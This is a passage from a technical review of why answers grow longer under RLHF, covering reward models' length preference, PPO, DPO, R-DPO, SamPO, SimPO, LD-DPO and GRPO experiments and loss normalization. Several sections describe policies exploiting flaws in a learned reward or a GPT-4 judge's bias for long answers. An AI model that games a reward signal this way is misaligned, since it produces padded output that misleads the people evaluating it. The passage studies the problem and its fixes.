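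Singhal and colleagues credit the length-only policy's win rates to the KL penalty, which may steer the policy away from repetitive filler. Without the penalty, win rates on WebGPT and RLCD fell even though the answers got longer. PPO may also have made the policy's sampling less random, which tends to remove careless answers whatever the reward is. Nakano and colleagues note that reinforcement learning reduces a policy's entropy, the randomness of its output. One test would be to compare the length-only policy with the supervised model sampled at a lower temperature, which also reduces randomness.

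Beating the supervised model is weak evidence that a reward model has captured human preferences. Such win rates were standard evidence at the time, and they often came with longer answers. *AlpacaFarm* reported gains with both human and simulated feedback, but mean response length in its experiments rose from 278 characters after supervised fine-tuning to 570 with the best of 16 samples and 637 after PPO. The paper gives the last figure in "tokens", apparently by mistake.

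### How a small imbalance in the data grows

The preference data favor length only slightly. Always choosing the longer answer picks the preferred one in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs and at most 63.1% of pairs in the other datasets, yet the reward models' scores follow length closely.

Part of the explanation is that a correlation measures how much of the variation in reward goes with length, not how steep the slope is. Under Bradley–Terry, a reward model based only on which WebGPT answer was longer would score that answer higher by log(0.557/0.443), or 0.23. That is a modest preference, but the model's scores would depend entirely on length. Human choices also depend on accuracy, relevance, clarity and chance. If a reward model learns the modest length preference but not those other features, length accounts for more of the variation in its scores. WebGPT's reward model was right on 61.5% of held-out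 pairs, less than 6 points better than always picking the longer answer.

The slope of reward against length may have been about right. Nearly all of the 0.82 gain on WebGPT came with 130 more tokens, or about 0.006 per token. At that rate, a lead of 0.23 corresponds to a difference of 37 tokens. If the two answers in a typical pair differed by roughly that much, the reward model gave length no more weight than the annotators' choices implied.

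Policy optimization then enlarges the preference. At β = 0.04, a reward advantage of 0.23 for the longer answer multiplies its odds under the optimal policy by e^(0.23/0.04), or about 300. The annotators' odds were 1.26 to 1. So even with a perfectly calibrated reward model, optimization would turn a 56% preference into a near-certainty if nothing else in the reward offset it. Shapira and colleagues describe the same process for sycophancy, in which a bias in the comparisons produces a gap in reward, and that gap makes the policy drift.

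A small length imbalance in a dataset should therefore not reassure us much. In the data that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, preferred responses average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. The paper concludes that length has only a limited influence on preference. That is a reasonable description of the data, but it does not limit how far a policy trained on that data could drift.

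### Easy pairs and hard pairs

The length preference may come from how the reward models were trained. Singhal and colleagues found that a reward model's confidence stayed low on most pairs during training, and that its confident rankings, right or wrong, usually favored the longer answer. The pattern was strongest on WebGPT, which also had the lowest non-length gain under PPO.

To test whether a small set of easy, length-driven pairs corrupts the training, the team kept only the roughly half of the data with confidence near zero. On WebGPT, the correlation between length and reward fell only from 0.72 to 0.67. On Stack it fell from 0.55 to 0.31, but accuracy dropped from 70% to 59.5%. The length preference was evidently not confined to the easy pairs. These results better fit the team's broader explanation, that reward models rely on length when they cannot learn much else. Reward models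 built on the larger 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 were only slightly more accurate.

### Attempts to hold length down

The team next tried to stop the growth by changing PPO, then by changing the preference data. The table gives mean length in tokens and the win rate against standard PPO. "Failed" means the reward did not rise during training.

| Run | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
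| Standard PPO | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Higher KL coefficient | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Reward scaling | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
| Length penalty | failed | failed | 72, 44% |
| Long answers omitted | 127, 48% | failed | failed |
| Balanced data | not run | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Augmented data | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Easy pairs removed | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

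Raising the KL coefficient β from 0.04 to 0.12 kept WebGPT answers at 120 tokens but barely affected the other two datasets. At higher values, PPO did not converge. The WebGPT answers were shorter than theory predicts. If the chance of stopping is the same at every token, the KL penalty can keep a linear length reward from pushing answers to the cap only when that reward is below about 0.01β per token, which is 0.0012 at β = 0.12. The WebGPT slope of 0.006 is five times that, so the optimal policy should have kept writing until it reached the cap. The policy may have stopped earlier because real answers have natural endings and writing past them incurs a large KL penalty, or because a stronger penalty slows learning.

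Reward scaling subtracts a running mean from the reward and divides by a running standard deviation. On WebGPT, the supervised model's answers averaged 100 tokens and a reward of −0.45. PPO with reward scaling reached 128 tokens and −0.05, while standard PPO reached 230 tokens and 0.25. Against standard PPO, the supervised model won 42% of comparisons and the scaled run won 49%. Most of the improvement that the judge could detect came with the first 28 extra tokens. Another 102 tokens raised the reward by 0.30 with almost no effect on the judge. If the reward were calibrated to the judge, standard PPO would have won about 57% of its comparisons with the scaled run, but it won 51%.

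For the length penalty, Singhal and colleagues added (1 − len(y)/N)σ to the reward, where N is close to the supervised model's mean length and σ is a moving average of the reward's standard deviation. For the omission run, they replaced any answer more than 24 tokens longer than N with a random one from the same batch. Each method failed on two of the three datasets. They take this as a sign that length plays a major role in PPO. The penalty may also have been badly tuned, although they tried several variants that failed similarly. *ODIN* (2024) later tested the length penalty again and proposed removing the effect of length inside the reward model instead.

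None of the changes to PPO brought length down to the supervised model's level or raised the win rate above standard PPO's. The share of the reward gain that came from length also stayed about the same. PPO was evidently optimizing the reward it was given.

### Changing the preference data

To balance the data, the team discarded pairs until longer answers won as often as shorter ones for every size of length difference. On WebGPT, the resulting reward model scored 52.6%, barely better than chance, so most of the original model's predictive power had come from length. The team did not train a policy on the balanced model.

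Balancing worked on Stack. It cut the correlation between length and reward from 0.55 to −0.09, and the PPO policy wrote answers of 148 tokens, compared with 203 for the supervised model. The judge preferred these answers to standard PPO's much longer ones 57% of the time. Yet the balanced reward model's held-out accuracy was only 61.9%, compared with 70% for the original. The less accurate reward model produced the better policy because part of the original's accuracy came from favoring longer answers, which helped it rank the test pairs but was harmful as a training target.

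The 256-token cap could have contributed to this win, since it cut off most of standard PPO's answers on Stack and may have made them look unfinished. But policies trained on augmented data hit the same cap and won 58%, so truncation is not needed to explain a result of this size.

On RLCD, by contrast, balancing lowered the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.62. Balancing removes the link between length and preference in the training pairs, but the policy's replies differ from the text in those pairs. If its longer replies contain more of something else that the reward model scores highly, such as specific suggestions, scores will still rise with length. Singhal and colleagues did not test this explanation.

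For data augmentation, the team labeled rejected answers as preferred over random answers to other questions, which added 25% more pairs. These pairs reward relevance without favoring any particular length. The correlation between length and reward fell to 0.35 on WebGPT, 0.37 on Stack and 0.43 on RLCD, with no loss of accuracy. Answers on RLCD still grew to 112 tokens, longer than under standard PPO. A lower correlation means length explains less of the reward, but the reward per token can remain high enough to lengthen answers.

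### Were 230 tokens outside the data?

The policy's average of 230 tokens per answer was probably not an unusual length for WebGPT's preference data, although answers in that data average 169 tokens. If their lengths varied as much relative to the mean as those of the preferred Reddit summaries that Park and colleagues measured, the standard deviation was about 62 tokens, and roughly one answer in six was longer than 230.

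The cap during training gives a stronger reason to look inside the data. PPO on WebGPT was limited to 156 tokens per answer, less than the average in the preference data, so every score that shaped the policy went to an answer of ordinary length. The policy learned from the reward to keep writing up to 156 tokens, and it kept writing past that point when the team raised the cap to 256 for evaluation, so the last 74 tokens of a 230-token answer were beyond any length rewarded in training.

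WebGPT is therefore mainly a case of the second gap, in which the data cover the length but do not separate length from content. Wang and colleagues argue that a reward fails in regions where the evaluator had little training data. Their account does not quite fit WebGPT, because the region was well represented when measured by length alone.

It may have been thin in other respects. Nakano and colleagues collected the comparisons from models that were mostly 25 times the size of Llama-7B and wrote from passages they had found on the web. In such answers, more text could easily mean more evidence. A 7-billion-parameter model without a browser has to write the same amount from memory. Asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the supervised model gave one sentence about muscle memory. After PPO it wrote seven, mentioning pain, safety, personal choice and medication, and concluded that it was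 mostly a matter of choice and comfort. Some of the extra length was useful. On a multiple-choice question about what a magnet can separate, the supervised model chose paper and plastic cups, while the PPO policy correctly chose iron and aluminum nails and explained why the other options fail.

RLCD is a better candidate for drift beyond the data, since its policy averaged 94 tokens and the training replies averaged 45. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) gives the clearest case, from PPO on Reddit summaries. Preferred summaries in the data were slightly longer than rejected ones. After PPO, the policy's summaries had doubled in length and were much longer than either group. The team averaged five reward models, each built on a separately pretrained base, hoping that disagreement among them would expose such errors. But all five scored longer summaries higher,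 and so did their average. Reward models trained on the same comparisons can extrapolate the same way, so their agreement does not show that they are right.

### What later work confirmed and changed

Length growth also appeared outside small academic experiments. *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024), the developers' account of training a Chinese chatbot, reports that answers grew by 75 tokens with PPO and 110 with DPO. The PPO model performed better than the DPO model, even though its answers were shorter.

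Other features drift from small imbalances too. Eisenstein and colleagues found that about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in a dialogue dataset used a list format. After PPO, roughly half of a policy's answers did. When they rewarded factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and included fewer numbers. As in Singhal and colleagues' harmlessness result, the direction of drift depended on the reward and not on PPO.

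In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested reward models more cleanly by rewriting answers to strengthen one feature at a time, such as wordiness or jargon, while trying to keep the rest of the content fixed. The models chose the wordier version 60.1% of the time. Averaged over five features, a feature's presence correlated at +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with human choices on the same pairs. Jargon is a similar case to length. When only one answer in a training pair contained jargon, annotators had chosen that answer 54.4% of the time, and on the rewritten jargon pairs the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time.

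Length is still an available shortcut in some new preference data. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) calls it "a trivial shortcut" in pairs of answers generated by Qwen and Gemma models. But reward models no longer always favor the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* (2026) varied the length of correct answers to grade-school math problems and checked whether reward models still ranked them above incorrect ones. An older model based on DeBERTa did better when the correct answer was long. Some state-of-the-art models did worse when it was long, apparently because they had learned to penalize length.

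## DPO models that wrote answers twice as long as their training data

Park and colleagues found in 2024 that DPO models can write answers much longer than those in their training data, even though DPO, unlike PPO, never scores the policy's own responses during training. Their experiments also come closest to showing a reward that appears to have no length preference on the responses used to check it but tracks length on the responses the trained policy writes.

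### A reward model inside the policy

In place of a reward model's score, the DPO loss uses the policy's *implicit reward*:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}$$

In DPO, if β = 0.1 and the policy is twice as likely as the reference policy to write a response, the implicit reward is 0.1 × log 2, or 0.07. Every possible response has an implicit reward, including those that no annotator saw. The policy is by construction optimal for this reward, so any error in the reward already changes what the policy writes, whereas an error in a PPO reward model does harm only once the policy produces responses that the model scores wrongly.

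The DPO loss barely constrains responses outside the training data. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* gives an example with three possible responses to one prompt. Annotators compared the first two twice, preferring each once, and never evaluated the third. A policy that treats the first two alike minimizes the loss, even if it produces the third almost every time. The paper also reports training a small recurrent network on a single preference between two sequences. Under DPO and two related methods, both sequences became less likely, and a substantial share of the probability went to other sequences.

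In a language model, where the probability goes depends on how the network generalizes. For example, the model can easily become slightly less likely, across all prompts, to end its answer.

### Twice the length from a small imbalance

Park and colleagues trained the open model Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's dialogue data and on Reddit summaries. After supervised fine-tuning, they ran DPO with β set to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05 and sampled answers to 256 held-out prompts.

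Preferred answers in the data were barely longer than rejected ones, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 for dialogue and 37.9 against 35.2 for summaries. The DPO policies still wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data.

Doubling in length put the summaries almost entirely outside the training data. A 76-token summary is 2.7 standard deviations above the mean for preferred summaries, and if lengths were normally distributed, only 0.3% would be longer. Dialogue lengths vary much more. If every token had the same chance of ending a reply, about 14% of preferred replies would be more than twice the average length. The dialogue policy therefore mostly moved to lengths that were present but uncommon in its data.

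### The implicit reward on and off the training data

To find the cause, Park and colleagues computed the implicit reward of the preferred and rejected answers in the feedback data and of new answers from the trained policies. On the feedback data, the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length. On the policies' own answers, length explained 30–46% of its variance (a correlation of 0.55 to 0.68).

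A developer who validated this reward on the feedback data would have found no length problem, but the same reward depended heavily on length when applied to the text the policy produced. No other experiment on length compares one reward inside and outside its validated range so directly.

In DPO, the policy defines the implicit reward, so a high implicit reward for long answers only means that the policy writes them more often than the reference policy does. The comparison therefore does not prove that a faulty reward caused the growth.

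Some of the correlation is also arithmetic. The log ratio for a response is a sum over its tokens. On text that the policy wrote, the average term is a KL divergence and therefore positive, so the sum tends to grow with length whatever the policy prefers. Suppose that a policy differs from the reference only in its choice of words, and that both have the same constant chance of stopping. Let κ be the mean log ratio per token and 2κ its variance, as for two bell curves of equal width. If T is the length of a response and K = κE[T] is the KL divergence per response, the share of variance that length explains is

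$$R^2 = \frac{\kappa^2\,\mathrm{Var}(T)}{\kappa^2\,\mathrm{Var}(T) + 2\kappa\,\mathrm{E}[T]} \approx \frac{K}{K+2}$$

A divergence of only 0.9 to 1.7 nats gives an R² of 30–46%, even though this policy has no preference for length. On the feedback data, the average term can be negative, so the sum need not grow with length. Summing the terms could therefore be enough to produce part of the contrast that Park and colleagues observed.

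Further evidence suggests that the length preference was nonetheless real. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* repeated the regression on Reddit summaries with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. For every model size, R² was higher at smaller KL budgets, whereas it should rise with KL divergence if the correlation were purely arithmetic. The smallest model also had a much higher R² than the others, but that comparison is less informative because it had moved furthest from its reference. The policies also wrote longer answers, which they would not have done if they had changed only their choice of words.

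The length slope on the feedback data could also have been above zero but too small to produce a visible correlation. In the constant-chance model, halving the chance of stopping from 1/100 to 1/200 doubles the mean length and adds about 0.005 to the log ratio for each extra token. With β = 0.1, an answer 100 tokens longer than another gains an implicit reward of 0.05, enough to win 51.3% of comparisons under Bradley–Terry. A slope this small would not be noticeable in a scatter plot. The doubling could therefore come from a tiny preference for length that was already present in the data, with the reward behaving the same way outside it.

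Scoring several answers per prompt sampled from the reference policy would be a cleaner test. On those answers, each token's average contribution to the implicit reward is the negative of a KL divergence, so the reward tends to fall as answers get longer. If it rose with length instead, that would be hard to explain without a learned preference for longer answers.

### A loss that accounts for length

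Park and colleagues next changed the objective so that each token costs α:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here |y| is the length of the response in tokens. The optimal policy π\* and its normalizer Z(x) keep their usual form, with r − α|y| in place of r. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + α|y| + β log Z(x). As in standard DPO, the last term cancels in the Bradley–Terry loss, which leaves

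$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l) + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\Big)$$

Later papers call this method R-DPO. The sign of the new term is correct even though the loss is lower when the winner is longer, because training cannot change the lengths in the data. The term attributes part of the annotators' choice to length, so the policy is trained to account for less of it. With α = 0.01, the weight on a pair's gradient starts at 0.40 instead of 0.50 if the winner is 40 tokens longer than the loser, and at 0.60 if it is 40 tokens shorter.

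R-DPO kept average answer lengths much closer to the starting model's. At the same β, it had no statistically significant effect on win rate, which is how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answer to the dataset's preferred answer. It also made smaller values of β usable. R-DPO policies with a smaller β had win rates close to 20% higher on dialogue and 15% higher on summaries than standard DPO policies trained at β = 0.5, whose answers were about the same length.

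In a two-epoch run on dialogue, standard DPO's answers became almost twice as long as the starting model's within the first 10% of an epoch. That is roughly 130 updates (at 128 pairs per update, from a dataset of about 161,000 pairs), so the learning rate was still in its 150-update warmup. The win rate peaked at the same point, and further training raised only length and KL divergence. With the length regularization term, answers grew little and the win rate rose throughout training. The final regularized policy had a higher win rate than the standard one, with less than 40% of the KL divergence and answers a little over half as long.

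Learning length first would also explain why length accounted for a larger share of PPO's reward gain than the bell-curve model predicts. The early peak in win rate is harder to interpret because GPT-4, when used as a judge, tends to favor longer answers. Park and colleagues suspect that standard DPO exploited this bias and then failed to learn subtler features.

The length term does not prevent over-optimization in general. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, the win rates of length-regularized 2.8-billion-parameter policies still rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. At small KL budgets, these policies did worse than standard DPO.

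### The same KL divergence at different lengths

*BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) compared several of these methods on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 human annotators judged 10,461 pairs of answers. With a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, standard DPO gave answers of 385 tokens at a KL divergence of 0.033 nats per token, and R-DPO gave 311 tokens at 0.035. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, DPO gave 378 tokens at 0.018 and R-DPO gave 317 at 0.020. Any per-token KL limit loose enough to allow the R-DPO policies would also have allowed the DPO policies, which wrote longer answers.

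Limiting the divergence of whole responses would not distinguish DPO from R-DPO much better than a per-token limit. Multiplying per-token divergence by average length gives roughly 13 nats for DPO and 11 for R-DPO with the smaller model, and 7 and 6 with the larger one. These totals are many times the 0.31 nats needed to double the length when the chance of stopping is the same at every token.

Raising β shortens answers, as Park and colleagues found, but it also restricts every other change to the model. R² is higher at small KL budgets, which suggests that length accounts for more of the small change that remains.

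### Whether the sum over tokens is to blame

In a rival account, *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trace the problem to DPO's formula and not only to the preference data. DPO's implicit reward adds up one log ratio per token, and they argue that the extra terms inflate the reward for a long winner, while a short winner gets too small a reward. Their method, SamPO, randomly samples as many tokens from each answer as the shorter one has and sums only those tokens' log ratios.

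The inflation alone cannot explain the growth in the way they suggest. DPO weights each pair's gradient by σ(−m), where m is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's, so inflating the winner's reward reduces the pair's weight. The argument has to depend on the number of terms in the gradient itself.

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, offer a different derivation. They differentiate the loss with respect to the probabilities of the two answers and find that the sizes of the derivatives have the ratio

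$$\left|\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\pi(y_w|x)}{\partial\mathcal{L}/\partial\pi(y_l|x)}\right| = \frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi(y_w|x)}$$

This derivation does not establish a length bias either. The derivative of the loss with respect to the probability of a long preferred answer is very large because that probability is very small. But training adjusts the network's weights, and a given change in the weights moves a small probability by a small amount, which cancels the effect of the large derivative. With respect to *log* probabilities, the derivatives for the preferred and rejected answers are equal in size whatever their lengths.

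The LD-DPO method may still work for other reasons. It gives full weight to all tokens up to the length of the shorter answer and multiplies the log probabilities of the longer answer's remaining tokens by a factor between 0 and 1, where 1 gives standard DPO.

The first update of training offers a simple check on the rival account. The policy still equals the reference policy, so every implicit reward is zero. Suppose that a single shared number, the log odds of stopping, sets the chance h of stopping at every token. Raising it slightly changes the log probability of a T-token answer in proportion to 1 − hT, because each of the T − 1 continuations contributes −h and the final stop contributes 1 − h. For one pair, DPO pushes the log odds of stopping in proportion to

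$$(1 - hT_w) - (1 - hT_l) = -h\,(T_w - T_l)$$

Summing over tokens can start the length growth only if preferred and rejected answers differ in average length. Otherwise, its effects on length cancel over the dataset.

A longer winner trains the policy to stop later under DPO, SamPO and length-averaged DPO. With h = 1/100, a 120-token winner and an 80-token loser, the push is −0.40 for DPO, −0.33 on average for SamPO, and −0.42 when each sum is divided by the answer's length and rescaled by the pair's mean length. *Limite 1B* (2026), a technical report on a model trained with length-averaged DPO, states that averaging removes the bias from unequal lengths. Averaging does put the two rewards on the same scale, but the policy can still learn a length preference from the labels.

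LD-DPO's push in this example, with a factor of 0.5, is even stronger at −0.70. Yet LD-DPO produced short answers, so later updates must matter more than the first. During training, summing log ratios over tokens can favor length even with balanced data, because implicit rewards on preferred answers often become negative. If every token in both answers has a log ratio of −0.05 and β = 0.1, the implicit reward of the 120-token preferred answer is 0.2 lower than that of the 80-token rejected answer, and the pair's weight rises to 0.55. With the lengths reversed, the weight falls to 0.45, so pairs with longer preferred answers have more influence on the policy.

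### Dropping the reference policy

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) goes further and removes the reference policy. Its reward is β times the average log probability per token, and the preferred answer's reward must exceed the rejected answer's by a set margin.

Without a reference policy, a preference loss has to divide an answer's log probability by its length. Each token lowers the total, so a long preferred answer starts with a much lower total than a short rejected one, and training has to raise its probability a lot to make up the difference. When Meng and colleagues removed the division from SimPO, the model wrote long, repetitive text. The rank correlation between length and average log probability was 0.82 without the division, 0.34 with it, and 0.59 for DPO. They acknowledge that DPO's reference policy already corrects for length in part, so SimPO's failure without the division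 is weak evidence against DPO's use of summed log probabilities.

The lower correlation did not reliably shorten answers. SimPO's answers were longer than DPO's in three of four training setups, by up to 26% on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 prompts.

### Testing the two accounts

The table gives average answer lengths in tokens. Four of the rows use UltraFeedback, a dataset of model-written answers that GPT-4 ranked. A dash means the source gives no figure.

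| Model and data | Source | Before | DPO | R-DPO | SamPO | SimPO | LD-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B, dialogue | Lu and colleagues | – | 250 | 246 | 113 | 15 | – |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | Lu and colleagues | – | 54 | 47 | 70 | 32 | – |
| Tulu 2 13B, UltraFeedback | Lu and colleagues | 262 | 372 | 250 | 339 | 336 | – |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, UltraFeedback | Lu and colleagues | 421 | 422 | 377 | 375 | 375 | – |
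| Llama 3 8B Instruct, UltraFeedback | Liu and colleagues | 326 | 393 | 318 | 368 | 374 | 308 |
| Llama 3 8B Base, UltraFeedback | Liu and colleagues | 167 | 235 | 155 | 200 | 194 | 144 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, MultiPref | Ferrara and colleagues | 289 | 385 | 311 | 421 | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MultiPref | Ferrara and colleagues | 310 | 378 | 317 | 383 | – | – |

If the sum over tokens were the main cause, SamPO should undo most of the growth. It roughly halves the length of dialogue answers and removes 30–51% of the growth in the Tulu row and the two Llama rows from Liu and colleagues. But its answers are longer than DPO's on Reddit summaries and with the smaller model on MultiPref, and about the same length with the larger model. R-DPO, which is designed to account for the effect of length on annotators' choices, reduces length more consistently, except in dialogue, where it barely differs from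 DPO, contrary to the result of Park and colleagues. Lu and colleagues list the same dialogue length, 246.28 tokens, for R-DPO and another method, so the R-DPO figure may be a copying error.

SimPO's 15-token dialogue answers are no success. Where a preferred answer in the data offers to send some links, SimPO's policy just replied "Sure!"

The best support for the rival account comes from an experiment with deliberately lopsided data. Lu and colleagues took two subsets of UltraFeedback, one in which the preferred answer was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. Models trained with DPO averaged 51.0 on five benchmarks with the first subset and 40.6 with the second, including a near-total collapse on an instruction-following test. SamPO averaged 50.8 and 49.7 on the same subsets. Since both methods used the same data, the way DPO adds up tokens must have contributed to the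 collapse. However, these are accuracy scores, and Lu and colleagues report no answer lengths for the two subsets.

The preference labels also affect answer length, even when the algorithm stays the same. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared DPO using GPT-4o's labels with DPO using a simple rule that counted the larger model's answer as better. Training on GPT-4o's labels led to answers about 200 characters longer.

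MultiPref provides a sharper test because its annotators favored length and markdown formatting about equally. An answer at least one and a half times as long as its partner won about 73% of the time, and so did an answer with markdown against one without. With the 0.5-billion-parameter model, DPO lengthened answers by 96 tokens but raised the share with markdown by only 3.5 percentage points, which was within the noise. So how strongly the labels favor a feature does not determine how far it drifts. The sum over tokens does not seem to explain why length moved more, because SamPO removes that sum and gave even longer answers. The ease of writing more fits the results better, although other differences between the two features could contribute.

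PPO gives another reason to doubt that the sum over tokens is the root cause. PPO policies also get longer, even though their reward model gives each response a single score. Together, the experiments suggest that a preference in the labels starts the growth and that DPO's formula changes its size by an amount that varies widely between datasets.

### Newer and larger models

In later experiments, DPO typically lengthened answers by much less than a doubling. Liu and colleagues found increases of 8–41% across six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. In the MultiPref experiments, answers grew by 33% with the smaller model and 22% with the larger. Even Park and colleagues report, in an appendix, an increase of only 9% for Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter Microsoft model, after DPO on UltraFeedback.

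Stronger models may depend less on length. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found this among Pythia models, and Liu and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B needed a weaker correction than the older Llama 2 13B. But many of the newer starting models had already gone through preference training and wrote long answers, which left less room for length to increase. Lu and colleagues also tested SamPO on a 72-billion-parameter model and found that human annotators accepted 78% of SamPO's answers and 72% of DPO's, but they did not report the answers' lengths.

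R-DPO needs careful tuning on newer data. Ferrara and colleagues used α = 0.005 on MultiPref because α = 0.02 cut answers to 138 tokens, less than half the starting model's average. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) added R-DPO to iterative DPO, which repeatedly collects preferences on the policy's latest answers. The best α shortened answers by only about 6%.

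Ferrara and colleagues estimate how much annotators favor the longer answer during training, instead of fixing α by hand. Their method, BA-DPO, adds this estimate to the loss when one answer is much longer than the other, and it removed about half of DPO's lengthening. They also prove that votes alone cannot distinguish a bias that all annotators share from real value in longer answers. Subtracting a constant from the bias and adding it to the reward of every long answer leaves the predicted votes unchanged, but the resulting policy writes long answers more often. In their experiments, the starting model determines by default how the preference for length is divided between bias and reward, because training begins from that model with the estimated bias at zero.

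## Length growth caused by the loss or by truncation

DPO's sum over tokens can affect answer length even when the preference labels stay the same. The losses used in PPO and GRPO can also affect length, and this is easiest to study without a reward model. For mathematics and programming, developers often train with *verifiable rewards*, where a program checks the final answer and returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This kind of reward has no learned bias toward long answers, yet answers often get much longer during training.

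### One penalty spread over many tokens

GRPO scores whole answers but updates the policy token by token. If G answers to a prompt earn rewards r_1 to r_G, every token of answer i gets the same *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

With two correct answers out of eight, each correct one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Leaving aside the limit on the size of each update, training follows the gradient of

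$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{A_i}{T_i}\,\log\pi(y_i\mid x)$$

where y_i is answer i and T_i is its number of tokens. The log probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so each token has a weight of A_i/T_i. The division by T_i creates the length effect. A penalty of −1 spread over 100 tokens is −0.01 per token, but over 1,000 tokens it is only −0.001, so training discourages each step of a long failure less. It also reinforces each step of a long success less.

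Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, object that this argument looks only at the denominator, when a longer answer also adds terms to the sum. The constant-chance model shows that the division matters all the same. As in the calculation for DPO, raising the log odds of stopping changes a T-token answer's log probability in proportion to 1 − hT, where h is the chance of stopping. Suppose that a policy has made an early mistake and every continuation fails, with an advantage of −1. The mean length is 1/h, so 1 − hT averages zero, and a loss that sums over tokens leaves the chance of stopping alone. Dividing by T changes the average to

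$$\mathrm{E}\left[\frac{1-hT}{T}\right] = \frac{h\log(1/h)}{1-h} - h$$

which is 0.037 for h = 1/100. Multiplied by the advantage of −1, it becomes a push against stopping. After an opening that always leads to success, the push is equally strong in the other direction.

The division therefore lengthens failures and shortens successes if the policy can predict from the text so far which outcome is more likely. If it cannot, and success is unrelated to length, the effects on length cancel on average because the advantages in a group sum to zero.

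### PPO on problems the model could not solve

Fatemi and colleagues looked for length growth where the reward could not favor any length. They used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it had failed in extensive sampling. Every answer received a reward of −0.5. Answers grew longer during training, and the loss fell as they did.

Their explanation depends on how PPO assigns credit. R, the actual reward minus the value function's prediction, counts in full for the last token, 0.95 times as much for the token before, 0.95² for the one before that, and so on. For any long answer these weights add up to about 20, so the loss averaged over T tokens is roughly −20R/T. If R is −0.5, the loss is 0.10 for a 100-token answer and 0.01 for a 1,000-token answer.

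The falling loss is weaker evidence than Fatemi and colleagues suggest. Since T is in the denominator, the loss would fall whenever failed answers got longer, whatever the cause. Even without division by length, the decay of credit can discourage stopping, because the end-of-sequence token receives the full penalty each time while most of the earlier decisions to continue receive almost none. The experiment rules out a reward that favors length, but it does not separate the effect of dividing by length from the effect of decaying credit.

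GRPO instead shortened responses on unsolvable problems. When all answers in a group fail, every advantage is zero and only the KL penalty remains. The model's outputs soon fell below 80 tokens, probably because short answers incur a smaller KL penalty.

PPO also shortened answers when it trained the model on problems the model could sometimes solve. After training on eight such math problems, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answers averaged 3,119 tokens over four benchmarks, down from 6,848. Average accuracy rose from 57.0% to 58.4%, although it fell by 1 to 3 points on each of the three math benchmarks. PPO can therefore lengthen or shorten answers, depending on how often the model answers correctly.

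### Removing GRPO's two divisions

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed removing the divisions by answer length and by the standard deviation. They call the result Dr. GRPO, for "GRPO Done Right". Their code divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens, instead of by each answer's length.

The standard deviation does not depend on length, but dividing by it changes how much each question counts. The standard deviation is 0.33 when one of eight answers is correct and 0.5 when four are, so this gives the harder question about 1.5 times as much relative weight. The division also rescales any variation in the reward that remains after a length correction.

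The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model on competition math with both GRPO and Dr. GRPO. At first, answers grew along with the reward under both. Under GRPO, they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On the test benchmarks, wrong answers were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO, and accuracy was about the same. The comparison removed both divisions at once, so it does not show how much each contributed, though division by length would be expected to make wrong answers longer.

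Liu, Chen and colleagues found the same problem in PPO code. All five popular open-source implementations they checked divided the loss by answer length, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where it is harmless because every training sequence has the same length. Some of the length growth that researchers had attributed to PPO may therefore have come from how it was implemented.

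### Current practice

Developers have not settled on one way to combine token losses. *ARLArena* (2026) lists four and names two as the most common. *Sequence averaging*, GRPO's default, averages the losses within each answer and then across answers. *Token averaging* divides the summed loss by the total number of tokens, so each token counts equally. Within a group, token averaging gives answers the same relative weights as dividing by a constant, so it removes the bias toward long failed answers.

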